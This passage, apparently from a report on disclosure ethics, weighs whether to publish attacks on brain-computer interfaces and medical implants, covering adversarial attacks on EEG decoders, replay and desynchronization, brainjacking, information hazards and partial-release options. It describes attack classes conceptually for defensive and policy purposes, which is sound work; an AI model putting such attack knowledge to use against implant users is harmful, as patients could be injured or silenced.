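The argument that others would find a weakness anyway also depends on when they would find it. Publishing a weakness that others would have found within a month gives defenders a month less to prepare, but publishing one that nobody else would have found for five years gives attackers five extra years to use it. Adversarial examples in general are already known, but a flaw in an implant's private software could otherwise stay undiscovered for a long time.

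### Premise 3: public evidence moves makers and regulators

The attacks on heart implants and insulin pumps give this premise some support. Pycroft and colleagues credit that research with prompting an FDA safety warning in 2013, followed by public workshops with industry. The FDA then issued guidance on device security, and section 524B took effect in 2023, 15 years after the defibrillator study. Ransomware attacks on hospitals had by then given Congress another reason to act.

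Regulators have responded much less to published attacks on learned models. The FDA's first draft guidance to cover adversarial examples in medical devices came nearly six years after the *Science* article and is still a draft. The rules for clinical laboratories still do not appear to require image fingerprints. Researchers have published attacks on EEG decoders since 2019, but neither the US nor the EU has a rule written for these attacks. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers all high-risk systems, and research on brain signals probably had little influence on it.

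The difference probably arose because the FDA could recall a specific product and question its maker after an insulin-pump attack. The agency also knew what made a radio link secure. A regulator responding to a paper on EEG decoders in general has none of these advantages.

Private warnings also work better than the argument for publishing early implies. In 2018 an outside researcher told Medtronic that a handheld device for programming its neurostimulators might hold unencrypted patient information on a memory card. Medtronic acknowledged the flaw publicly without having to be embarrassed first. Neurotech Reports, a trade newsletter, quotes the acknowledgement and reports that the US Department of Homeland Security rated the flaw as medium severity. St. Jude, on the other hand, had a private assessment of one of its weaknesses for about two years before the short seller's report. Companies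 seem to differ in how they respond, and a finder can't easily predict what a given company will do.

Publication can also reach people whom a private report to a single device maker would not. According to the FAQ, senior decision-makers at hospitals and insurers were investing heavily in machine learning but generally did not know that adversarial examples existed.

Those decision-makers needed to know that the weakness existed and how serious it was. The 2008 defibrillator study took this approach. The paper deliberately omitted details, but Kohno still hoped, in a University of Washington statement, that the research would be "a wake-up call for the industry". The decision-makers' need for information therefore supports publishing results early, but gives little reason to publish a complete method.

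### Premise 4: defences need many researchers, who need the details

The standard defence against adversarial examples requires a working attack. Chen, Wang and Wu (2024), in *Alignment-Based Adversarial Training (ABAT) for Improving the Robustness and Accuracy*, write adversarial training as two nested problems:

minimise over *θ* the average of [ max *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) over all *δ* with ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* ]

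The part in brackets is the search for the most damaging small change an attacker could make. The developer then adjusts the model's internal values, *θ*, to make that change as harmless as possible, and repeats the process many times. Developers can train a decoder this way only if they know how to attack it.

Early attempts on EEG usually made decoders worse for ordinary users. Chen and colleagues suspected that this was partly because brain recordings vary so much between people and between days. Their remedy is to align the recordings before training:

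*x̃* = *R̄*^(−1/2) *x*

Here *x* is a recording with one row for each electrode, and *R̄* is an average, over one session, of how strong the electrodes' signals are and how they vary together. Multiplying *x* by *R̄*^(−1/2) gives every session the same average pattern of strengths and relationships. The developer then uses the aligned data for adversarial training.

Chen and colleagues report that the decoders became more accurate and more robust in tests on five data sets and three network designs. Jia, Chen and Wu (2026), in *SAFE*, went further by training one decoder across many users without collecting their recordings in one place. Their method disturbs the model's internal values as well as its inputs during training. They report that it needs no calibration data from a new user and that it beat 14 other methods on accuracy and robustness across five data sets, one of them from people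 with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis.

This progress grew out of published attacks. Both teams trace their work to the 2019 study that first showed the weakness in EEG decoders. But they tested their defences on stored recordings against disturbances of limited size, not against replayed or mistimed signals like those in NERVE. No headset maker is publicly known to use either method.

Undefended decoders remain easy to fool. *AERIAL* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) tested EEGNet, a compact network that many EEG researchers use, on recordings of nine people imagining four kinds of movement. Its accuracy fell from 57% on ordinary recordings to 23% under attack, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. The accuracy of a second network, ShallowConvNet, fell from 58% to 42%.

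Rehman and Shafique mainly tested whether shrinking a network protects it from attack. Makers often remove a decoder's connections or store its numbers less precisely so that it fits on a low-power device. The shrunken versions of EEGNet that kept their ordinary accuracy were right only 22% to 24% of the time under attack. Attacks made for the full-size network also worked on the shrunken versions. Compared with attacks made specifically for each version, they did about 96% as much damage when half the connections had been removed and more than 99% as much when the numbers were less precise. Rehman and Shafique limit their conclusions to these two networks, one data set and digital attacks.

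Findings like these offer no defence, but they help makers by showing what not to rely on. More hopefully, *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure* reports that a small, specially designed network withstood attacks better than EEGNet and two other networks on two data sets.

Sceptics could reply that the most promising defences came from one laboratory, at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, which had also published many of the attacks and would have had the details even if it had published nothing. Still, the check on compression came from outside that laboratory, and outsiders have less reason to test a defence leniently. Research on medical images spread in a similar way. Fifteen months after the 2018 preprint by Finlayson and colleagues, *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019) built on it by studying how well defenders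 could detect such attacks.

The researchers who developed EEG defences needed general attack methods, public recordings and standard networks, but they did not need a working attack on a specific headset. The history of these defences is therefore good evidence for publishing methods, but it is barely relevant to whether working attacks on products should be published.

### Premise 5: few people are exposed during trials

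An attack on an experimental speech decoder might put a few dozen people at risk, but many thousands could be at risk if the same attack appeared after the decoder had gone on sale. Pycroft and colleagues similarly argued that it was better to discuss brainjacking while implants were relatively crude than several years later, when an attacker could do more harm with them.

The premise that few people use these devices yet is already false for some of them. More than 100,000 people had received deep brain stimulators by 2016. Wellness headsets usually go on sale without any clinical trial, so their period of low exposure ends that day. Outside researchers can seldom study a product before then because they can't buy it.

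The few people in a trial may also have more to lose. Someone with locked-in syndrome who speaks through an experimental implant can't simply switch to another product, and may keep the implant for years after the trial ends. They clearly bear the risks of publication, while most of the benefit goes to future patients. Whether they have a right to know about an attack is a separate question.

Privacy attacks are a further exception, because a recording that someone copies during a trial can do more harm after the participant leaves. Bagley and colleagues warn that someone could collect brain recordings now and wait for better models to interpret them. They cite a study that decoded more than fifty kinds of mental process from brain scans that other researchers had archived for unrelated purposes.

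A defender of early publication can answer part of this by pointing out that trials are small enough for the sponsor to warn every participant, switch off a risky feature or pause enrolment within days or weeks. This supports publishing after a short private notice, but not publishing at once, because the brief delay does little harm and the participants are the people most likely to be hurt.

The time available to influence a device's design is also short. The first implanted interfaces are now passing their trials, and sponsors have little wish to change a design once its trial is finished. Publishing an attack in the last month of a trial would put almost as few people at risk as publishing it in the first month, but might be too late to influence the product.

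### Class attacks and product attacks

Suppose one team finds a new way to fool most EEG decoders, and another finds that a particular company's stimulator accepts software from anyone. Rivals could easily discover the decoder attack themselves, because they work with the same public networks and recordings. No single company could fix the weakness after a private report, and other researchers would need the method to train and test defences. Premises 2, 3 and 4 therefore mostly hold for the decoder attack.

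The premises mostly fail for the stimulator. A stranger might need months with a hard-to-obtain implant to find the flaw, so secrecy could delay an attack considerably. The company is easy to identify and can add the missing check without help from other researchers. But if it ignores the report, premise 3 becomes relevant again, and the finder has a reason to tell the regulator and then the public.

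Low exposure can be a reason to publish early. If the stimulator is still in a trial, the finder can count the people at risk and the company can redesign it cheaply. The decoder attack affects future products, whose makers can still prepare for it, but it also affects headsets that people already own, so its finders can't claim that few people are exposed. They would have to argue instead that the attack is hard to carry out on a real wearer or that its harm is small.

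## The argument for restraint

A researcher who wants device makers to hear about an attack early may still have good reasons to keep part of it secret. The case for restraint rests on four claims. Publication helps attackers who could not have found the weakness themselves. Defenders can't use the details if no fix exists. An attack may injure the brain or body permanently. Some patients are worse off just from knowing that their device has a flaw. The first three claims support withholding a method while still giving a warning, but the fourth could justify withholding the warning too.

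### Who gains from a published attack

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) catalogues the ways true information can cause harm. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. For a brain interface, the equivalent would be a finished disturbance that takes over a specific speller. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable reader can develop alone, such as the discovery that a small shift in timing defeats an EEG decoder. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to a dangerous possibility that is already public.

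Attention hazards weaken the common defence that attackers could have found the same information elsewhere. Pycroft and colleagues used this defence for their paper on brainjacking. An attacker has many possible ways to do harm and must work out which are promising. A paper that ranks the weaknesses of brain stimulators could save them much of that effort, even if every fact in it was already public. But Bostrom set out only to list the hazards, and did not estimate how common or serious they are or weigh them against the benefits of openness.

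In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) offer a way to weigh some of the benefits and risks of disclosure. They wrote after a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because it feared misuse. Both OpenAI and its critics had borrowed arguments from computer security, and Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that those arguments applied to AI research in general.

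They ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, and whether they could use it. The people who gain most from a publication are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone": they are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. A simple formula captures the idea:

uplift = *a* × (1 − *d*)

Here *a* is the chance that an attacker could apply the published method, and *d* is the chance that they would have found it without the publication. The figures below are invented.

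| Attacker | *a* | *d* | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Skilled programmer | 80% | 10% | 72% |
| Well-funded laboratory | 100% | 90% | 10% |

If the paper came with code that anyone could run, the novice's *a* might rise to 60%, and so would the uplift. The laboratory would gain almost nothing from the code, because it could write its own. Shevlane and Dafoe likewise argue that the scientific insight in an AI publication matters most to capable people who fell just short of discovering it, and that the code matters most to people with less skill.

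One objection is that attacks on EEG decoders have been public since 2019, so *d* is already high. In the debate over text generators, people similarly argued that hostile governments could build their own. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that researchers should consider all potential wrongdoers, not only the most capable. They also reject the excuse that another team will soon publish the same result, and say researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That question is useful to a conference that sets rules for hundreds of papers, but less useful to a team whose rivals will post the same attack next week, because the team's silence would protect patients for only a few days.

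A second objection is that attackers mostly lack access or a motive, and a paper supplies neither. This is true of strangers, but a resentful carer or an abusive partner may have both. They can pick up the patient's headset or phone whenever they like, but they lack the skill to attack it. A ready-made tool could let them silence a speech device. Releasing code may therefore help these attackers most, and security researchers seldom have them in mind.

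AI models complicate the estimate because they raise a novice's chance of success both with and without the publication. Suppose a chatbot raises the novice's chance of applying a published method from 5% to 40%, but gives them only a 5% chance of finding the weakness without the publication. The uplift from publishing is then 38 percentage points. If the chatbot could find the weakness half the time, the uplift would fall to 20 points. The old experiment with GPT-4, which could exploit most flaws when given a description but hardly any without one, resembles the first case. Newer models can find many software flaws without a description, which brings ordinary software closer to the second case. An implant with private code is probably still closer to the first, so restraint is more useful there.

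### Details that defenders cannot use

Publication may still be worthwhile if it helps defenders more than attackers. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, this depends on whether defenders already know about the problem, how many more people would start working on it, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard the solution would be to spread. Publishing software flaws usually favors defenders, because patches are quick to write and install. Publishing research on uranium enrichment favors attackers, because a centrifuge design does not help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

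Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a weakness is "baked into the fundamentals of the system" or whether a superficial change could remove it. Adversarial weaknesses in learned models are mostly baked in. Shevlane and Dafoe also ask whether users would have to change physical hardware, which for an implant may mean surgery. Both conditions make a weakness harder to fix, so the case for withholding details is strongest for an adversarial weakness in a model that runs inside the body.

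Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases. Their conclusion does not transfer directly to attacks on decoders, because they were mainly concerned with AI that exploits social habits. In one of their examples, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and society can't easily stop people from recognising each other by voice. An attack on a speller does not depend on any such habit, so those who find one have to assess separately whether publishing it would reduce security.

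Adversarial training depends on published attack methods, but developers may already have enough of them. The first attack on an EEG decoder alerted manufacturers to a problem they had probably not considered. A twentieth attack on the same public recordings adds little to that warning but may give an attacker a better tool. It could still be valuable if it broke a defence that manufacturers were relying on, as the work on shrunken networks did.

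Letting the finder decide that no fix exists is also risky, because a team that specialises in attacking decoders may not know what a control engineer could do. The dose limit in GlucOS protects patients without repairing the learned model, and someone could design such a limit knowing only what a hijacked model might do. This supports publishing an attack's consequences even when the method stays private.

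Publishing a defence can also help attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe describe Grover, which researchers built to write fake news so that they could learn to detect it. When the team used its detector to filter Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect. An attacker could use a headset maker's published detector the same way, generating many false signals and keeping those that pass. A maker might therefore have reason to withhold the detector's settings even after describing how it works.

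### Injuries that nobody can undo

An attack on a brain implant may cause lasting harm, whereas most people can recover from a stolen password. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy*, worry that a hijacker could influence the brain circuits behind a person's emotions and motivation. The direct effects of deep brain stimulation often fade after it stops, although excessive stimulation can damage tissue. The indirect effects may last much longer. An attacker who altered someone's mood or impulses could lead them to gamble away their savings or injure another person, and switching off the stimulator would not undo the loss or injury.

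Pugh and colleagues also argue that the effect on autonomy is complicated. A stimulator often gives patients more control over their lives, for example by reducing a tremor. In some imagined cases, even an unauthorised change could strengthen one aspect of their autonomy, though that would hardly excuse the intruder. Removing the implant to prevent an attack could therefore take away some of the autonomy the removal was supposed to protect.

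Publishing an attack method is irreversible, whereas a team that withholds one can still release it later. When the danger is uncertain and the possible injury is permanent, this difference is a good reason to wait for more information.

But waiting can also have permanent effects. While the team stays silent, surgeons continue to implant the device in people who might have chosen a different one. The argument would also apply just as well every year, so a team that relied on it alone would never publish. It works best for a delay with a definite purpose, such as giving a maker time to add a limit on stimulation. It is stronger for weaknesses that could cause injury than for those that make a game misread a command.

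### Proposals for dual-use neurotechnology

Some ethicists think research on the brain needs its own safeguards against misuse. Ienca, Jotterand and Elger (2018) wrote *From Healthcare to Warfare and Reverse* in response to military funding of neurotechnology, including brain interfaces for soldiers and tools for interrogation. They proposed a framework that combines regulation in proportion to the risk, ethical guidelines specific to neuroscience, and efforts to make scientists more aware of misuse.

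The University of Basel's *From Healthcare to Warfare* (2018) proposes regulations and guidelines to protect people's mental privacy and integrity, and a code of conduct for military researchers. The three ethicists who wrote it opposed an outright ban on military neurotechnology because they feared it would delay treatments for people with Alzheimer's disease or spinal injuries and drive military experiments underground.

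Governments are still discussing how to govern neurotechnology. UNIDIR's *Neurotechnology Military Domain A Primer* (2025), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes the debate as emerging and warns that neurotechnologies could become disruptive military technologies.

Ienca and colleagues were writing about what people build and how they use it, so their framework gives little direct guidance on publishing an attack. But their objection to a ban also applies to attack research, because a ban would stop people who test defences without stopping anyone who works in secret. Awareness-raising is the most useful of the framework's three parts for a university team, since it could prompt the team to think about misuse before they finish the paper.

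*The Limits of Dual Use*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that the line between civilian and military uses has become too blurred to guide research on the brain, and favours identifying specific harmful uses instead. This is good advice for device security too. Almost any attack on a decoder is dual-use, so the label does not help a team decide what to withhold. The team would get a clearer answer by asking whether a carer could use the published code to silence a patient.

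### When knowing about a flaw does harm

Information can also hurt the person who receives it, even if nobody misuses it. Bostrom calls this a psychological reaction hazard and gives the example of a dying mother whose only son has been killed in a distant war. If the letter with the news arrives before she dies, she will spend her last days in despair instead of dying in peace.

Bostrom does not conclude that somebody should hide the letter. The mother might want to change her will, and concealing bad news may erode trust. Some theories of well-being also hold that ignorance of what matters most to a person is bad for them, even if it makes them happier. Security researchers face a similar choice when they find a flaw that no patient can do anything about.

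Kohno and colleagues isolate this choice in a hypothetical case they call Scenario A. Researchers find a flaw in a wireless implant that adds ten years to a patient's life. The maker has gone out of business, and nobody can update the software. Patients still use the implant, and new patients still receive it. Nobody will ever exploit the flaw, even if it becomes public, and other engineers would learn nothing from hearing about it. If the researchers told a large group, such as all the relevant doctors, the news would eventually leak, so they must tell everyone or no one.

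Kohno based the scenario partly on his experience as a co-author of the 2008 defibrillator study. The scenario is deliberately unrealistic. It has no attacker, so disclosure can affect patients only through what they know and what they do about it.

A consequentialist judges an action by its results. Kohno and colleagues measure the results in three ways, and all three favour silence:

- Health. Some patients would have the implant removed or refuse to have one, and could lose ten years of life. Others would keep it and live in fear of an attack that will never come.
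- Happiness. Fear and a shorter life expectancy would both reduce it.
- Preferences. If most patients would rather not know, as Kohno and colleagues assume, silence gives most of them what they want.

A duty-based analysis starts from what people owe each other. Kohno and colleagues follow Immanuel Kant, who held that we must never treat a person merely as a means. Patients have a right to make informed decisions about their own bodies, so the researchers have a duty to tell them. The duty remains even if most patients would have preferred not to know and some die sooner as a result.

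Computer security researchers often turn to the Menlo Report of 2012 for ethical guidance. It adapted the principles of the Belmont Report, which American medical researchers have used since the 1970s, and extended them to everyone computing research might affect. Two of its principles conflict in Scenario A: respect for persons favours disclosure, because it requires the researchers to let patients decide for themselves, while beneficence favours silence, because it requires them to avoid harm. The researchers could follow the Menlo Report conscientiously and still disagree, because they need a further rule to decide which principle takes priority.

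Both analyses have weak points. The consequentialist one considers a single decision, a version Kohno and colleagues chose deliberately. Another version, rule utilitarianism, looks for the rule that produces the best results across all cases. If researchers had a rule of hiding flaws whenever they thought patients would be happier not knowing, patients who learned of it could no longer take silence as a sign that their implants were safe. The resulting anxiety might affect far more people than the original flaw.

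The duty-based analysis depends on how much informed consent covers. In the United States, doctors generally have to tell patients about material risks, meaning those a reasonable patient would consider important. A flaw that nobody will ever exploit is arguably not a risk. American courts also recognise a narrow exception, called therapeutic privilege, for information that would itself seriously harm the patient. But in *Canterbury v. Spence*, an influential 1972 decision, the court warned that doctors may not stay silent simply because the truth might lead a patient to refuse treatment. Refused treatment is the main harm in Scenario A, so the exception would probably not cover it. These rules bind doctors, not security researchers, but they reflect long experience with the same conflict.

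### Changing the assumptions

Scenario A shows that silence could in principle be best for patients. Whether it ever is in practice depends on assumptions that we can relax one at a time.

Suppose first that an attack is possible. Let *T* be the number of years a patient would live without the implant, *b* the extra years it provides, and *p* the chance of an attack that kills the patient soon after the decision. Ignoring the risks of surgery, the patient can expect (1 − *p*)(*T* + *b*) years with the implant and *T* years without it. Keeping the implant gives the longer expected life if:

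*p* < *b* / (*T* + *b*)

For a patient with *T* = 10 and *b* = 10, removal makes sense only if the chance of a fatal attack exceeds 50%. If *T* is 20 instead, the threshold is one in three. The published research suggests no risk close to either threshold. Patients who gave up a life-extending implant because of a security flaw would therefore nearly always shorten their expected lives, as the consequentialist fears.

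Patients who stopped using a beneficial device after a warning would do so because they had misjudged the risk, and a doctor could explain this to them. The consequentialist case for silence therefore depends on how likely that explanation is to fail. The case is also much weaker for devices with small benefits, such as relaxation headsets, because someone who stops using one after a warning loses very little.

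A real risk of attack also complicates the duty-based analysis. Kohno and colleagues point out that if disclosure leads attackers to compromise more implants, the researchers have to consider the rights of those additional victims. The effect is hard to predict. Attackers may already know about the flaw, though publicity might still make them more willing to use it.

A patient can make an informed decision to accept the risk of an attack, but cannot make it for everyone else on the network. *Patient informed consent, ethical and legal considerations*, a paper on heart implants, explains that most of these implants reach the internet through a second device, such as a bedside monitor or a phone, and that a single weak entry point could affect the hospital as well as the patient.

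When patients can do something about the flaw short of surgery, beneficence favours disclosure too, because patients who do not know about the flaw cannot ask for such a precaution. Much of the conflict then disappears. *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion* recounts that former US vice president Dick Cheney had an implant modified because someone might send it a fatal command. Doctors switched off its wireless function in 2007, and the public heard about it only in 2013.

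The assumption that engineers have nothing to learn from a flaw is rarely true of machine-learning models. Makers are still deciding how to use these models in implants, so knowing about a flaw in an abandoned product could influence the design of a new one. The decision to disclose should therefore take future patients into account.

Researchers also have more than two options. In the United States, they could hand the decision to the FDA, which could work with healthcare providers on a careful message to reduce alarm. In 2021, the FDA recommended that such messages use plain language and be honest about what remains unknown. Nobody has an equivalent role for wellness headsets, so researchers who find an attack on one would have to write the warning themselves.

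Finally, the maker might still be in business. Kohno and colleagues consider the easiest version, in which the maker is cooperative, and conclude that both kinds of ethics favour telling it first. In another version, the maker would sue to block publication and would never write a patch, so telling it privately would leave patients worse off than telling the public directly. In a third, it would sue but also fix the flaw at once, so private notice would protect patients but harm the researchers. The lead researcher might be a doctoral student who cannot graduate until the lawsuit ends. Researchers in that position should be especially suspicious of arguments that favour their own careers, whether those arguments are for private notice or against it.

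Some of these dilemmas are avoidable. Kohno and colleagues suggest code escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of the software and can use it to write patches if the manufacturer goes out of business. For a device with a learned model, the escrow would probably have to include the trained model and the data needed to test a replacement. Someone would also need the money and authority to distribute updates.

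### Second Sight's retinal implants

Implants have been abandoned in real life. One was Second Sight Medical Products' Argus II, which partly restored vision to people with retinitis pigmentosa, a genetic disease that destroys the light-sensitive cells of the eye. Its 60 electrodes on the retina stimulated what remained of the visual system. According to *Brain-computer interface commercialization*, European regulators approved it in 2011 and the FDA in 2013. Users could see only simple shapes in black and white, but one described making out a singer on stage and the stripes of a crosswalk.

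Second Sight began phasing out the Argus II in 2019 because of financial trouble. In March 2020 it announced that it was laying off 80 of its 108 employees, and it stopped offering upgrades, as Healthcare Packaging's *Second Sight Leaves Patients with Obsolete Implants* reports. More than 350 people worldwide had received the implant, according to Fierce Biotech's *Fantastic technology and a lousy company*. If a part failed, patients could have the device surgically removed or keep it in the eye, where it could interfere with an MRI scan.

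Barbara Campbell had used the implant for four years when it shut down in a New York subway station during rush hour. According to an account on Science Friday, she heard a few beeps, and then the patches of light and dark disappeared.

The Second Sight case resembles Scenario A in that patients depended on a product that nobody would maintain. But the danger, which was considerable, came from ordinary wear. There was no attacker and no reported security flaw. Second Sight had turned to a brain implant called Orion and was barely still in business, so it could have warned its patients, whereas the maker in Scenario A no longer exists.

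Patient Safety Learning's *Bionic eyes* reports that one user, Ross Doerr, said the company failed to contact any of its patients after its financial difficulties in 2020. A warning would have been upsetting, and no patient could have repaired the implant, but users could have taken more care of the external parts, practised getting around without the implant, or discussed removal with a doctor before they needed a scan. This suggests that bad news can be useful even when no fix exists. Patients can often make plans that a security researcher would not think of.

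The philosopher Anders Sandberg compares the case with smart products that stop working when their makers withdraw support, and asks in *Your eyes will be discontinued* what responsibility a company has for devices that become part of people. If a company has a lasting duty to its users, that duty should include telling them when support is about to end, because the warning matters most when the company can no longer fulfil its other duties to them.

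### How patients and doctors respond to warnings

Scenario A assumes that some patients would give up a beneficial implant after hearing about a security flaw. There is hardly any direct evidence on how many would, but doctors have long experience with recalls for other faults. In 2006 Gould and Krahn reported in *JAMA* on 2,915 Canadian patients whose defibrillators were under safety notices. Doctors replaced 533 of the devices. Complications forced 31 of those patients (5.8%) to have another operation, and two patients died. In the whole group, the faults caused three devices to malfunction, none of which harmed the patient.

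The replacements therefore did more visible harm than the faults, though they were not necessarily all mistakes, since some of the replaced devices might have failed later. The harm shows that a warning can lead to injuries when the response involves surgery. A warning about hackers could have a similar or perhaps stronger effect, because many people find a deliberate attack more frightening than a faulty part.

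When the FDA announced the St. Jude pacemaker update in August 2017, it advised against precautionary removal of the implants. The update took about three minutes, during which the pacemaker ran in a backup mode. Besides the small chance of total failure, the agency expected about 161 updates in 100,000 to revert to the old software and about 23 to erase the patient's settings. Clinic staff can deal with both problems, which is one reason patients could not install the update at home.

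*The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* cites a study in which three-quarters of the patients left their next visit without the update. It is unclear how many refused it and how many were never offered it. The low uptake suggests that doctors and patients did not panic, but it also means that most of the patients' devices still had the flaw after the public warning, at least for a while.

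Some doctors reacted more strongly to the short seller's report on St. Jude. A cardiologist on the board of MedSec, the company that found the flaws, recommended against using the implants. New patients who followed such advice might have received a competitor's device instead, with little disadvantage. Patients who already had a St. Jude implant did not have that option. A warning can therefore burden current patients more than future ones.

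Patients may also reject the remedy. In 2010 Denning, Kohno and colleagues interviewed 13 people with heart implants and showed them mock-ups of eight security systems. The patients found some of the workable systems undesirable, partly because of the systems' cultural associations or effect on their self-image. The sample was small, but the interviews suggest that researchers should not assume they know which risks patients would rather live with.

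On the whole, this evidence supports careful warnings more than silence. Most of the documented harm came from operations and updates, which doctors can discuss with each patient, rather than from knowledge alone. A vivid presentation of an attack can also cause harm that the facts themselves would not, which Bostrom calls an evocation hazard. A video of a dying mannequin and a dull advisory may convey the same flaw, but the video seems more likely to persuade someone to refuse an implant.

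### The costs of silence

Restraint protects some patients but leaves others unwarned. A person choosing between two brain stimulators may pick the vulnerable one, and will then have it for years. Doctors who have never heard that an attack is possible are also unlikely to look for one when a stimulator behaves strangely.

Official records may not reveal the problem either. The 2012 study *Security and Privacy Qualities of Medical Devices* searched the FDA's databases of recalls and harmful events, found only one entry specifically related to security or privacy, and concluded that the FDA needed better ways to collect such data. The absence of reported victims is therefore weak evidence that secrecy is working.

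Silence also makes it easier for companies to avoid responsibility, as St. Jude's unpublished assessment showed. According to Healthcare Packaging, Second Sight still promised users "the capacity for future hardware and software upgrades" on its website after it had stopped providing them. Patients were unlikely to find out until journalists investigated. A researcher who keeps a flaw quiet to protect patients may mainly be protecting the manufacturer, and it is hard to tell which while only the two of them know about the flaw.

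The secret may also get out. Embargoes on software vulnerabilities already fail quickly, and a secret about an implant may have to last for more than a decade. In that time, students graduate, reviewers change jobs, and companies go bankrupt and sell their files. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may infer that the hidden idea is valuable. *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's memoir that Bostrom considers rather dull, became a bestseller when the British government tried to ban it.

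If the flaw leaks, an attacker may also learn of it while patients and doctors still believe the device is safe. Patients who later hear about it from the news will also learn that somebody decided not to tell them, and may distrust the next warning, including any advice to keep their implant.

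## Choosing how much to publish, when and to whom

Most of the researchers in earlier cases released only part of their work or limited who could see it. The 2008 defibrillator team published its results but left out details that an attacker would need, and the team that fooled DNA screening gave its code only to approved readers. A researcher who has attacked an EEG decoder or a brain stimulator has the same options, and can revise the choice as a fix gets closer or details start to leak.

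### Options between silence and full release

Privately notifying a maker, regulator or coordinator protects patients while somebody works on a fix. This fails when the recipient ignores the report or has too many reports to handle. Renee Dudley and Doris Burke reported in a ProPublica story, republished on Techdirt's *vulnerabilities* page, that Anthropic's Mythos model found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in one Microsoft product in April 2026 alone. Microsoft's engineers could not patch bugs as fast as the model found them, and a small headset company has far fewer engineers.

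Private notice also gets harder as the number of recipients grows. Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, compares October's flaws in PHP to the flaw Dan Kaminsky found in the internet's address system, which many companies had to fix together. She expects many more such cases, because people using AI are now searching the same widely shared code. An attack that works on most EEG decoders would involve as many companies, but they would have no shared code to repair.

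A general warning describes the danger but not the method. For example, a team might announce that a stranger within radio range can take over a certain type of headset. Buyers could then question the makers, and users could avoid relying on the headset for anything important. The warning fails if it is too vague to act on or shows an attacker where to look. Madhavapeddy's AI agent needed only a rough description to build a working attack on a web library. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) highlights faster patches and releases as the response, but implant makers could hardly move that quickly. However, a rough description reveals less to an attacker when the device's code is private.

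If the team publishes results without code, readers learn how often the attack worked, under what conditions and usually why, but have to write the attack code themselves. This used to stop people who could run a program but not write one. AI models can now write much of the code from a clear description, so the team may have to leave details out of the description too. Each omission makes it harder for other researchers to check the result.

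With delayed details, the team announces the weakness now and releases the method on a set date. The date keeps some pressure on the maker and assures other researchers that they will eventually be able to check the work. But the details can come out early. *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit* (Space Rogue, 2026) describes a serious flaw from November that other companies published about six hours before the agreed time, when the vendor had not yet released its patch. The risk grows with the number of people who know. If 20 headset makers each had an independent 3% chance of leaking a secret, the chance of at least one leak would be about 46% (1 − 0.97²⁰).

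Giving code to vetted users lets qualified people repeat the experiment and build defences. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* notes that the agreements for the DNA-screening data include non-disclosure terms, but if a user leaks the material anyway, nobody can undo it. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) makes the same point about dangerous biological data, and reports that more than 100 researchers want some of it controlled in the way health records are. Device security has no archive that vets users, so a team would have to vet applicants itself and decide which of its rivals may check its work.

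The team can also publish the attack with a defence, as *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure* did with its more robust network. This gives makers a possible fix to work on. However, attackers can use the paper the day it appears, while patients gain nothing until a maker builds the defence into their device. A defence tested only against the attack in the same paper may also fail against an attacker who knows how the defence works.

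### The release of EEGle

EEGle, the framework used to find the NERVE attacks, is an example of the open approach. The abstract of its September preprint offers it "to the community". Neither the abstract nor Madhavapeddy's blog post mentions vetting users or warning headset makers, though the team may have done either without announcing it.

The release is a good warning because it gives makers a list of five kinds of attack and a way to test for them, which a small company without security staff probably could not build alone. Notifying makers privately first would have helped most with the ordinary software flaws, and less with desynchronization, for which no published defence exists.

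How much a public tool helps an attacker also depends on the attack. Bagley and colleagues describe replay as the simplest method, so a tool adds little to it. Forging a new EEG is harder than forging a heartbeat signal, because the attacker has to reproduce both the shape of the signal at each electrode and how the signals vary together. Software that automates this gives an unskilled attacker more help. The team's finding that generative AI makes attacks easier for non-experts could support either publishing or withholding the tool, because attackers may need EEGle less than they would have a few years ago, but more of them can now use it.

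If the framework's parts can be separated, the best compromise would probably have been to release the tests for radio links, file permissions and replay to everyone, and to give the forgery and desynchronization tools only to manufacturers and established laboratories until a defence existed. The full release is still fairly easy to justify for game headsets, since an attacker also needs access to the signal and the likely harm is small, but it is harder to justify when people depend on a similar decoder to speak or to move a wheelchair.

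### What conferences require

Researchers who publish attacks usually want a place at a leading conference, which gives the organisers some influence over disclosure. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) warns that publishing security research can itself cause harm, and suggests that researchers often neglect ethics because they are unaware of their work's possible effects.

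USENIX Security, one of the main computer security conferences, has changed its rules three years in a row. For 2025, USENIX required authors to consider ethics thoroughly but not to follow its guidelines precisely. For 2026, USENIX required an ethics appendix with every paper. By default, authors had to:

- identify everyone whom the research or its publication might affect;
- describe the possible harms, including violations of rights that cause no tangible damage;
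- explain what they had done to reduce the harms and which ones remained;
- justify separately the decision to do the research and the decision to publish it.

Under the 2026 guidelines, USENIX also expected authors to report a vulnerability to the responsible parties as soon as they found it, and to state whom they had told and what happened. It could reject a paper if the authors had told nobody before submitting and had no convincing reason. For a widespread weakness, the guidelines suggested reporting it to a coordinator such as CISA, which is sensible for an attack that works on most EEG decoders. Approval from a university ethics board was not enough, because such boards often don't know computer security well. The guidelines also said that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to publish.

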